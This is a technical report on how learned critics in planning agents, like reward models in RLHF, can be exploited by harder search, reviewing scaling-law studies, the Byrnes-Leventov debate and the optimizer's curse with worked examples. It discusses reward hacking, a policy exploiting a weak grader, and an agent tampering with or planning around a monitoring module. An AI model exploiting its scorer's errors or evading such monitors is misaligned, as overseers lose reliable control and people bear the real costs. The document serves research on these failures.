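# Overoptimization of trainable critics that predict future cost

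## The trainable critic, the planner and the dispute over them

Some proposed AI agents plan by predicting the outcomes of many courses of action and carrying out the one with the lowest predicted cost. Part of the predicted cost comes from a *trainable critic*, a learned function that estimates the cost still to come after a given state or action. Overoptimization of the critic is a failure in which searching harder yields plans with lower predicted costs but higher real costs. Researchers have measured this kind of failure in the reward models used to train language models. It is much less clear whether it also happens in agents that plan using a critic, because few people have tested it directly.

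The best-known design for such an agent comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper with no experiments, sketches an agent that learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to plan. LeCun now has money to build on this design. His company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to develop systems that choose actions by predicting their consequences, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

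### The parts of the agent

The agent's *world model* predicts the states that a sequence of actions would lead to. The *actor* proposes those sequences and improves them. A cost module turns each state, whether perceived or predicted, into a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's discomfort. The number is a sum:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

$IC$ is the *intrinsic cost*, a fixed function that nobody trains. It scores how bad the present state is. LeCun's examples for a robot include force overloads, dangerous temperatures and low energy reserves, and he would add social terms, such as one that makes human pain costly to the agent. He wants this function to be immutable so that the agent's behaviour cannot drift as it learns. $TC$ is the trainable critic, which predicts the intrinsic cost that lies ahead. Both terms are weighted sums of submodules, and a further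 module, the configurator, sets the weights to suit the task. (Choosing a good intrinsic cost is a hard problem of its own; everything below takes the intrinsic cost as the agent's true objective and asks how well the critic predicts it.)

A delivery robot with a half-full battery, three streets from its charger, has a low intrinsic cost because nothing is wrong yet. A good critic would still predict a higher future cost for that state than for the same battery level next to the charger. In principle the agent could work this out without a critic, by running the world model far enough ahead and adding up the intrinsic cost. LeCun includes a critic because long simulations take a lot of computation, and because he wants the configurator to be able to give the agent subgoals, each with its own learned cost.

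### How the critic learns

LeCun gives the training rule as a diagram and one formula. During planning episodes the intrinsic cost module writes triplets into a short-term memory: a time $\tau$, the state $s_\tau$ at that time, and the intrinsic cost $IC(s_\tau)$ of that state. To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state $s_\tau$ together with the intrinsic cost on record for a later time, $IC(s_{\tau+\delta})$. It then adjusts the critic's parameters to shrink the squared gap

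$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2$$

Suppose the robot was far from its charger at two o'clock and its battery ran flat at three. The intrinsic cost at three o'clock becomes the critic's target for the two o'clock state, and the critic's output for similar states goes up.

A function that minimizes squared error over many such pairs approaches the average later cost of the states in memory that resemble $s_\tau$. The critic should therefore be fairly reliable where the memory holds many similar states, but where it holds none, the network extrapolates. The average also depends on the agent's policy when it filled the memory. A state that usually led to high cost under a clumsy policy might lead to low cost under a better one, and vice versa.

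As written, the rule uses only the cost at one later moment, so costs at other times do not affect the target. LeCun presents this as the simple scenario and mentions richer targets, such as an expected discounted sum of future costs, $\sum_k \gamma^k\, IC(s_{\tau+k})$ with $\gamma$ below 1, or a full distribution over future costs.

The critic is mostly meant to learn from what really happened, but the states in memory may be ones that the agent perceived or ones that the world model imagined while planning. The agent can compute the intrinsic cost of an imagined state exactly, but the state may never occur, so the world model's mistakes carry over into the critic's training target. The paper is also ambiguous about what goes into the memory. In the passage on critic training, LeCun has the agent store only intrinsic costs. In his account of the planning cycle, the agent also stores the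 critic's outputs for later use in training the critic. If the targets included those outputs, the critic would be *bootstrapping*, that is, learning partly from its own later predictions. LeCun compares his scheme to A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method whose critic bootstraps, but he doesn't say whether his critic should do the same. Four months before the position paper, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed "how precisely to train the critic" among the parts of the design still to be defined, and the position paper left a fair amount of this undefined.

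### How the actor searches

LeCun's agent can act in two ways. In what he calls Mode-1, a trained policy maps the current state straight to an action, without consulting the world model or the cost. In Mode-2 the actor plans, and this is where search against the critic takes place:

1. The perception module estimates the current state $s[0]$.
2. The actor proposes an initial sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states $s[1], \dots, s[T]$ that would follow.
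4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores: $F = \sum_t C(s[t])$.
5. The actor changes the sequence so as to lower $F$, and the agent repeats the prediction and scoring until it has settled on a low-cost sequence.
6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, stores the states and costs, and starts again from whatever state it now perceives.

Control engineers have used this scheme, called model-predictive control, for decades. As LeCun says, his agent differs by learning its world model and the critic part of its cost function.

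How the actor lowers $F$ matters a good deal for overoptimization. LeCun prefers gradients. Every module is differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change in each action would affect $F$ and adjust all the actions at once. For problems with discrete choices or sudden jumps in cost, he suggests gradient-free methods such as tree search and dynamic programming. Gradient descent on a neural network's inputs can find inputs with extreme outputs that random sampling would almost never find, which is an advantage if the extreme output is correct.

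Planning is slow, so the agent in LeCun's design also trains its Mode-1 policy to imitate the action sequences that Mode-2 finds. The policy can then act without a search or provide a starting point for the next one. If a search has exploited a mistake in the critic, the policy learns the exploit too.

A plan's predicted cost can be wrong for more than one reason. Suppose for simplicity that the critic scores only the final state (in LeCun's formula it scores every one). Write $\hat s$ for the predicted states, $s$ for the states that would really follow, and $L(s)$ for the true long-run cost from $s$ onward. The true cost of the plan minus its predicted cost is then

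$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[IC(s_t)-IC(\hat s_t)\big] + \big[TC(s_T)-TC(\hat s_T)\big] + \big[L(s_T)-TC(s_T)\big]$$

A perfect world model would make every bracket zero except $L(s_T)-TC(s_T)$, which is the critic's own error. Attributing a planner's failure to the critic therefore requires checking whether the predicted states were right.

### Reward models, Goodhart's law and optimization pressure

Much of what people know about overoptimization comes from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which should give higher scores to outputs that people would like more. They then train the language model to produce outputs with high scores, usually with the reward model frozen. The main difference between what a reward model and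 a critic predict is that a reward model scores an output, or a step of one, without forecasting a long chain of consequences. In this report, *scorer* means any learned function that a planner optimizes, whether critic or reward model.

The common worry about both goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. *Goodhart's law* now refers to the general point that a measure becomes a worse guide when people optimize it. Overoptimization is a specific and rather strong version, in which optimizing harder against the scorer still raises the score but makes the true outcome worse. A scorer may be much too optimistic about the winning plan, and extra search may bring diminishing real gains, but neither counts as overoptimization unless extra search does harm.

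Work on reward models speaks of rewards to raise, whereas LeCun speaks of costs to lower. The translation is a change of sign. If a plan has true cost $J$ and predicted cost $\hat J$, its true return is $G = -J$ and its predicted return is $\hat G = -\hat J$. The *optimistic error* is

$$\hat G - G = J - \hat J$$

which is positive when the plan is worse than its score: value too high, or equivalently cost too low.

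*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a search favors plans that the scorer rates well. The simplest measure is the number of candidates. In *best-of-N* selection, the planner draws N plans and keeps the one with the best score, so a larger N means more pressure. A planner can also choose at random with a bias towards good scores, for instance with probability proportional to $p_0(a)\,e^{-\hat J(a)/T}$, where $p_0$ is the distribution of plans without selection and $T$ is a temperature. Lower temperatures mean more pressure. For gradient planners, the obvious measure is the number and size of the steps.

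To compare methods, researchers often ask how far the search has moved the distribution of choices away from $p_0$. If $p$ is the distribution after optimization, the *KL distance* is

$$d = \sqrt{D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)}, \qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

For best-of-N with no tied scores, the KL divergence is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. Sixteen candidates give $d \approx 1.35$ and a thousand give $d \approx 2.43$, so about sixty times as much sampling less than doubles the distance. Best-of-N is a gentle optimizer by this measure. In contrast, a planner that always returns one exact sequence of continuous actions has an infinite KL divergence from any smooth reference distribution. KL distance can't be used to compare two such planners, so one has to count steps instead.

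### The dispute

LeCun (2023) argues in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a talk at MIT, that an agent built this way would be steerable and controllable because it "must satisfy objectives". On his account, nothing in a language model's token-by-token generation forces the answer to meet a goal, whereas the planning agent can only output what minimizes its costs. Designers can include guardrails, which are immutable cost terms that apply to every predicted state. He concludes that a dialogue system of this kind would not need RLHF.

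Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a session summary, records the same position: objective-driven systems with built-in guardrails would be safe by construction. LeCun compares the level of risk to that of air travel, where careful engineering and regulation keep it low. His latest public remarks are consistent with this but don't address the critic in particular. Observer reported that at a Paris conference in June 2026 he described AMI's systems as understanding consequences and choosing the best actions accordingly. The most recent interview, Forlini's (2026) *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, covers the year's incidents with rogue AI agents and his plans for the company.

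The argument does establish that the agent will pick plans with low *predicted* cost, to the extent that its search works. For a guardrail inside the planning horizon, that is nearly as good as it sounds, because the agent computes the guardrail exactly and only the perception module or the world model can make the prediction differ from reality. Past the horizon, only the critic represents future cost, so the guarantee is only as good as the critic. LeCun's slides list a related problem, planning with inaccurate world models, among those still to solve, along with the need to prevent bad plans in uncertain parts of the space. In his position paper, he suggests minimizing a mix of the average cost and its variance across several predicted futures. That would steer the agent away from plans for which the world model's predictions disagree, but it would not correct a critic that assigns the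 same wrong cost to all of those futures.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works mainly on agents of this general type, doesn't think LeCun's design would be safe as described. His main objection is that nobody yet knows what function to use for the intrinsic cost to make the agent kind or controllable. He also raises a separate problem with the critic. It learned from the states in its memory, but a capable agent will consider plans that look nothing like those states, particularly if it can invent new technology. The critic will probably predict a much lower cost for some of these plans than they really have, and the actor will tend to find them because it searches for the lowest predicted cost. A human observer would see the agent exploiting a glitch, even though the agent's own scoring would rate the plan as a brilliant idea. Byrnes compares this to adversarial examples, which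 are inputs that somebody has tuned to make a neural network go wrong. Here the agent's own search does the tuning, and nobody knows how to make neural networks robust to inputs that an adversary picks from far outside the training data.

A toy case shows why the amount of search matters. Suppose the critic correctly predicts the costs of 999 plans in every thousand, all of which are 10 or more, but predicts a cost of 2 for the remaining plan, whose true cost is 50. An agent that draws ten plans and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost will choose the bad plan about 1% of the time. With a thousand draws, it will do so 63% of the time, and with five thousand, over 99%. The critic's average error is small and is the same in all three cases.

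These numbers rest on three assumptions that Byrnes needs to show are true: the bad plan exists, the search can reach it, and its predicted cost is lower than those of the plans that are actually good. If the critic's errors were small compared with the real differences between plans, searching harder would mostly find better plans. The designer could also restrict the agent to plans that resemble its past experience. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but he expects the obvious versions to cripple the agent's ability to learn new things or do research. The main difficulty seems to be that planning is valuable because the agent can choose from a wide range of plans, but that range includes plans the critic never learned to evaluate.

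Roman Leventov replied to Byrnes and argued that a modified form of LeCun's architecture might be alignable. He doesn't deny that a planner would find the critic's anomalies, but says that the same problem is unsolved in humans, and gives ambitious AI developers as an example. He suggests giving the agent a module that tracks how much of a plan's appeal comes from social cost terms and how much from instrumental ones, such as power and resources. If the balance looked unusual for the context, the agent would plan again, at a higher level of abstraction or with a reconfigured actor. He also suggests extra critic components that would judge whether a plan meets the standards of disciplines such as epistemology, ethics and the sciences. Leventov acknowledges that the monitoring module could fail, that the agent could tamper with it, and that the approach depends on an enormous amount of science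 that doesn't exist yet. Byrnes answered that he had no idea what code one would write to get such critic components, even if only one person's opinion of good philosophy or physics mattered.

Another difficulty is that the extra critic components would themselves be learned functions, and their outputs would go into the sum that the actor minimizes. They would help to the extent that they make mistakes on different plans from the original critic, which one can't assume if they all learned from similar data. The monitoring module might sit outside the sum, which would be better. But if the agent keeps planning until the monitor accepts a plan, it is selecting for plans that the monitor accepts, including any it accepts by mistake.

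Byrnes, Leventov and LeCun ran no experiments. They were arguing about a long-run critic in an agent that nobody had built.

### Fresh targets, and when they arrive

The analogy with RLHF fails in LeCun's favour because the critic, unlike a frozen reward model, keeps getting true targets from the intrinsic cost. If a language model stumbles on a kind of output that a frozen reward model scores highly but is in fact terrible, nothing in the training run will lower that score. If the critic predicts too low a cost for straying from the charger, the search will find plans that stray, the robot will carry one out, and the battery will go flat. The intrinsic cost registers this, and the next round of training raises the critic's output at the states where it was too low. On this view, hard search is even useful, since it shows where the critic is wrong.

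The contrast is less clear in practice. Developers can collect new human comparisons and retrain a reward model between rounds of RLHF. And some of the critics in LeCun's design wouldn't get true targets of this sort. He allows for critic submodules that the agent infers from watching expert teachers, which makes them similar to reward models. A critic that trains on imagined states, meanwhile, learns what the world model predicts would happen.

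The more serious rejoinder is about timing. LeCun recommends that the agent use reinforcement learning to adjust the world model or the critic only when a plan fails to yield the predicted outcome. By then the agent has already acted on the error, which is tolerable if the result is a flat battery but much less so if the damage is irreversible. The critic also doesn't learn while the agent is working out a plan, so the search uses a fixed scorer, as in RLHF. Replanning after every action helps somewhat because the agent starts again from the real state, but it scores the new plans with the same critic until the cost has arrived and the critic has been trained on it. Even then, correcting the critic at one group of states may leave other anomalies for the next search to find. Whether acting corrects the critic faster than the planner finds new mistakes is an empirical question, and ordinary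 reinforcement learning provides some evidence on it.

The first question is whether searching harder against a learned critic eventually lowers the true return or merely stops improving it. The second is whether keeping the critic separate from the actor and training it on its own targets makes its optimistic error grow more slowly as the search intensifies.

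## How reward models degrade under optimization

To tell whether a critic fails in the way reward models do, we need a fairly exact description of how reward models fail. This requires measuring two things at each level of optimization pressure: the score that the search is raising, and the quality that people wanted. Measuring quality is expensive because it requires many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges. Their measurements are still the reference point for later work. Both their study and the later work concern reward models that score finished answers to prompts, and involve neither a long-run critic nor a world model.

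### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they call the gold reward model, as a stand-in for humans. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. The policy, the language model that writes the answers, had 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers optimized its answers against each proxy using either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score throughout. They set the unoptimized policy's average gold score to zero and scaled the scores to have a standard deviation of one.

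Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. The pattern was much less regular on single prompts. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten candidates, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which is correct. From 100 candidates, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the gold model rated far lower. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge.

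The gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model. It does not measure any further gap between the gold model and what people want, a limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

### The two curves

Write $R(d)$ for the average gold score at KL distance $d$. For best-of-N, the curve that fits is

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

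$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for the two methods and depend on the proxy. In the best-of-N curve, $\alpha$ is the real gain per unit of distance at the start of the search, and $\beta$ determines how quickly further search erodes that gain. In the reinforcement learning curve, $\alpha$ is the gain at $d = 1$, where the logarithm is zero, and $\beta$ again controls the erosion, which sets in more gradually. (This second curve has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so the authors don't expect it to hold near there.)

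Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Independent, well-behaved noise in the score would make the gains smaller than predicted but would never reverse them, so the decline must have another cause.

The peak of the best-of-N curve follows from setting its slope to zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

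The score peaks at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$, which a caption in the paper mislabels as the maximum score. The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, and beyond it the search does worse than picking an answer at random. The same derivation gives a peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

Take two made-up scorers, both with $\alpha = 1$, one with $\beta = 0.2$ and the other with $\beta = 0.4$. The first peaks at $d = 2.5$ with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. The second peaks at $d = 1.25$ with half that gain. In numbers of candidates, the difference is much larger:

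| Candidates (N) | KL distance d | True gain, β = 0.2 | True gain, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

The first scorer peaks at about 1,400 candidates and the second at about 12. Testing the first scorer with up to 1,000 candidates would show only improvement, and even at 60,000 the loss from the peak is only 7%. Likewise, when an experiment on a planner shows no decline, the search may have been too small to reveal one.

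Gao and colleagues chose the form of their best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000. When they then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, the curve predicted the new gold scores well, although this sixtyfold increase in N raises $d$ by only about 30%. They also fitted the reinforcement learning curve at low KL and extrapolated it successfully, but they had already seen the full range of data when they chose its form. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which rose roughly in line with $d$ and ended up higher than their fits predicted.

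### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ could be held constant across all sizes, so the improvement came from a falling $\beta$, meaning that the larger proxies mainly degraded less as the policy moved away from its starting point.

More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

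Policy size had little effect on overoptimization, which is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner. Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues note that they tested only two sizes.

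"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tests penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point, which is standard practice in RLHF. The penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at any given distance. It only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping training early would have. According to the paper, this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

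For planners, the more important warning from Gao and colleagues is that KL distance shouldn't be used to compare the optimization pressure of different methods. Reinforcement learning moved much farther in KL than best-of-N, both in reaching its peak gold score and in declining from it. A policy can move a long way in directions that affect neither the gold score nor the proxy score, and a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. KL distance is still good enough for ordering the runs of a single method. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

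All of these results are for a frozen proxy. The nearest equivalent to a critic that keeps learning is a reward model that developers retrain between rounds. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would imply if a policy covered the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with the same coefficients each time. The gain becomes

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

which puts the peak $k$ times farther out. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, most of all when they trained each new proxy on the comparisons from every round so far. But for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth whatever they tried.

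Wolf and colleagues also found that a policy that had overoptimized early often failed to recover with further training, whereas restarting from the original policy was safe. This suggests a problem for an agent whose fast policy imitates its planner, since retraining the critic wouldn't by itself undo an exploit the policy had already learned.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

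Some newer training methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model. They train the language model to increase the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with both measured against a reference model. The ratio of the two models' probabilities for an answer serves as an implicit reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these methods on a summarization task, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 judged the summaries in place of a gold reward model.

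The win rate again rose and then fell as KL increased. Many runs peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-N curve, fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain. The smallest models began to decline almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, a variant with a different loss function. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports the same rise and fall for existing methods, with peaks after 30–40% of the data.

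Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that the preference data don't cover. Suppose the data contain two answers, A and B, and people preferred A once and B once. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever the probabilities of A and B have changed by the same factor relative to the reference model, even if the trained model now gives nearly all of its probability to a third answer that isn't in the data.

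Overoptimization can occur without a separate, frozen scorer. Here the same network is both scorer and policy, and performance still peaks and then falls. We can't tell from this experiment whether separating the critic from the actor would reduce overoptimization or make it worse, because nobody ran a matched comparison with a separate reward model.

### How far the data let one optimize

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, propose one for the attainable gain. If a proxy has learned from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$ (which is $d^2$), they find that the gain in true reward scales roughly as

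$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

In their model, every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the average gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two terms correspond to two limits on the search. A divergence of $K$ lets the policy do about as well as picking the best of $e^K$ random answers, and the best of that many normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ above the average. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so no search can beat the best of the relevant ones on average. Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons comes within a constant factor of the limit.

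A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score across values of $N$ up to 8,192. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were free of noise, and about 95–96% when they were noisy. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted far worse. For the smallest proxy, however, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and slightly better with noisy labels, so although gains clearly grow very slowly with data, the square root is less certain.

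In practice, $K$ should grow like $\log(pM)$. For best-of-N, $K$ is roughly $\log N - 1$, so doubling the number of comparisons $M$ justifies drawing about twice as many candidates. The resulting improvement is modest. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%, and doubling the data again would add less than 3%.

The law gives the rate at which the budget should grow but not the budget itself, because nobody knows $p$ for a real task. The theoretical limit is flat once $K$ passes $\log(pM)$, which explains why extra search stops helping but not why it starts to hurt. The harm depends on the mistakes a particular proxy makes. Aouad and colleagues also assume that nobody uses the rewards to choose which answers to compare. A critic that learns from the states its planner visits breaks that assumption, which may help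 the critic.

### Results that don't fit

The rise and fall itself has mostly held up in later work. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) lists several other groups that saw it in best-of-N selection. The related claims about accuracy, size and a predictable peak have held up less well.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, and had weak evidence for this. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, give reason to doubt that accuracy on a fixed test set is a good guide to how well a reward model will work in training. They trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, then used the judges to train other models to write stories. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed test pairs at every size, but judges that answered immediately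 trained the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Within one training run, a judge with 79.2% accuracy was more useful than a later version of it with 82.3%.

The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. When a different model compared 80 pairs of the resulting stories, it preferred the writers trained by the immediate-answer judges in only 42, too close to half to show which writers were better. Still, the result is a reason not to certify a critic by its average error on old data.

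*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one, but that such a model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. A planner that samples plans and selects among them should therefore benefit from better ranking, provided the ranking improves on the plans it considers.

The evidence on policy size is mixed. With one of the reasoning judges, Raychev and colleagues saw their two smallest policies peak near the end of about 460 training steps, while a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and an 8-billion one at around step 130. This looks like the faster exploitation by larger policies that Gao and colleagues expected but didn't find, although they measured optimization by KL distance rather than training steps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026),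 however, trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the same weak grader, and the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of stronger models rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three.

A KL distance that is safe for one model does not seem to carry over to another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies training without the usual regularization towards a reference model. It found severe overoptimization in a 2.8-billion-parameter model at KL levels similar to those that a smaller and a larger model reached without immediate collapse.

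The benefit of larger reward models seems to hold best within a single model family. Raychev and colleagues got clear gains from larger judges in one family. But *HARVE* (2026), which tested eight public reward models from several families on deliberately flawed answers, found that one with 20 billion parameters did worse than some with 3 and 8 billion on most kinds of flaw. (This was a static test with no optimization, so it says nothing about where any of their curves would peak.)

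The true reward doesn't always rise at first. In the best-of-N experiments of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), it sometimes fell from the first extra samples. In those cases, $\alpha$ in the best-of-N curve was zero or negative, and any amount of search lowered the true reward.

### What to look for in a critic

A comparable experiment on a critic would hold the critic fixed, plan from the same starting states with more and more candidates, carry out the chosen plans and record their true return. This is easy to do in a simulator, and it requires no gold model because the intrinsic cost is computable. As the number of candidates grows, the critic's predicted return should keep rising, while the true return should peak and then fall. Researchers have since plotted such curves for robot planners.

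If critics degrade as reward models do, a larger critic from the same family, or one trained on more varied data, should have a higher peak at a larger N. In the best-of-N formula, this mostly means a smaller $\beta$. If the peak stayed in place as the critic grew, the cause would more likely be something else, such as the world model. A critic can also fail badly without following either formula. If its one disastrous mistake is rare enough, as in the toy case of the bad plan among a thousand, fits to smaller searches won't reveal it.

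## What selecting by an imperfect score does to the true outcome

When a planner picks the plan with the best score, some of the effects on the true outcome can be proved mathematically, regardless of what the scorer predicts or how it learned. The results in this section apply to a single choice with a frozen scorer. Most of the people who proved them were thinking of reward models, and one group was thinking of long-run critics, but the same algebra applies to both. The results also hold whether an error in a plan's score comes from the scorer or from a world model that predicted the wrong states.

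### The optimizer's curse

Even when a scorer is unbiased, meaning its error on each plan averages zero, the true value of the highest-scoring plan will tend to be lower than its score. This is because a plan usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because the scorer overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied it in decision analysis, where analysts rank options by their estimated value.

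The proof is short and needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. Let $G_i$ be the true return of plan $i$ and $\hat G_i$ its score. Let $k$ be the plan with the highest score and $b$ the plan that is really best. Then

$$E[\hat G_k] \;\ge\; E[\hat G_b] \;=\; G_b \;\ge\; E[G_k]$$

The planner chose plan $k$ because it scored at least as well as plan $b$. The score of $b$ is right on average, and no plan has a better true outcome than $b$. So, on average, the score of $k$ is at least as good as its true outcome, and the average difference between the two is the expected optimistic error of the chosen plan.

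With three options that are all worth exactly zero and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three scores averages 0.85, all of it error. The curse is milder when the options really differ, because errors then determine the choice less often. As Smith and Winkler (2007) acknowledged in a correction, their original figures greatly understated the curse in such cases. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 in the original paper, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the disappointment is 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time. A planner that samples many similar plans is usually closer to the high-disappointment end of this range, since more sampling tends to produce more plans close in value to the best one.

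The optimizer's curse, in which the top-scoring option's score tends to overstate its value, differs from overoptimization because it can occur without making the choice worse. If three options are equally good, picking the one with the highest score does no harm. The inflated score matters when the agent compares the winning plan with an alternative whose value it knows better, such as stopping to ask for help. An agent that takes the top score at face value will go ahead with the plan too often.

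### Two scorers with the same squared error

Harder search can affect the true return very differently depending on the scorer, as two made-up examples show. In both, the planner draws N plans at random and keeps the highest-scoring one.

The *noisy scorer* makes a small error on every plan. True returns and errors are independent, and both have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Half of the variance in the scores therefore comes from true return and half from error, so a plan that scores $\hat G$ has a true return of $\hat G/2$ on average. At N = 16, the highest-scoring plan has an average score of about 2.50 and an average true return of about 1.25. At N = 256, these averages rise to about 4.00 and 2.00.

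The *glitchy scorer* is exactly right about 99 plans in every hundred, and those plans have standard normal returns. The remaining plan is worth −3 but scores 7. An ordinary plan practically never reaches 7, so the planner picks a bad plan whenever it draws one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^N$. If $m_N$ is the average of the best of N standard normal draws, the expected true return is

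$$0.99^N\, m_N \;-\; 3\,(1 - 0.99^N)$$

| Candidates (N) | Noisy: score | Noisy: true return | Glitchy: score | Glitchy: true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 4.55 | −0.19 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.68 | −2.56 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.00 | −3.00 |

With ten candidates, the two scorers perform almost equally well. With more candidates, the noisy scorer overestimates its choices by a growing amount, but those choices keep improving. The glitchy scorer's choices peak at N = 11, with a true return of about 1.11, and then get much worse.

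Both scorers have a mean squared error of exactly 1 (the glitchy scorer's error of 10 on one plan in a hundred contributes $100 \times 0.01$). LeCun's rule for training the critic minimizes squared error, so training could produce either one with the same loss. Accuracy on random pairs of plans would favor the glitchy scorer, which ranks 98% of them correctly compared with 75% for the noisy scorer, even though the glitchy scorer is far more dangerous to search against.

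Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected before seeing it. For the noisy scorer, this means halving every score. The predictions are then right on average, but the planner still picks the same plan because halving all the scores doesn't change their order. The correction would change the choice if the scorer were less reliable for some plans than for others, since the less reliable scores should shrink more. For the glitchy scorer, the right correction turns a score of 7 into −3, but only someone who already knew about the glitch could apply it.

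### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

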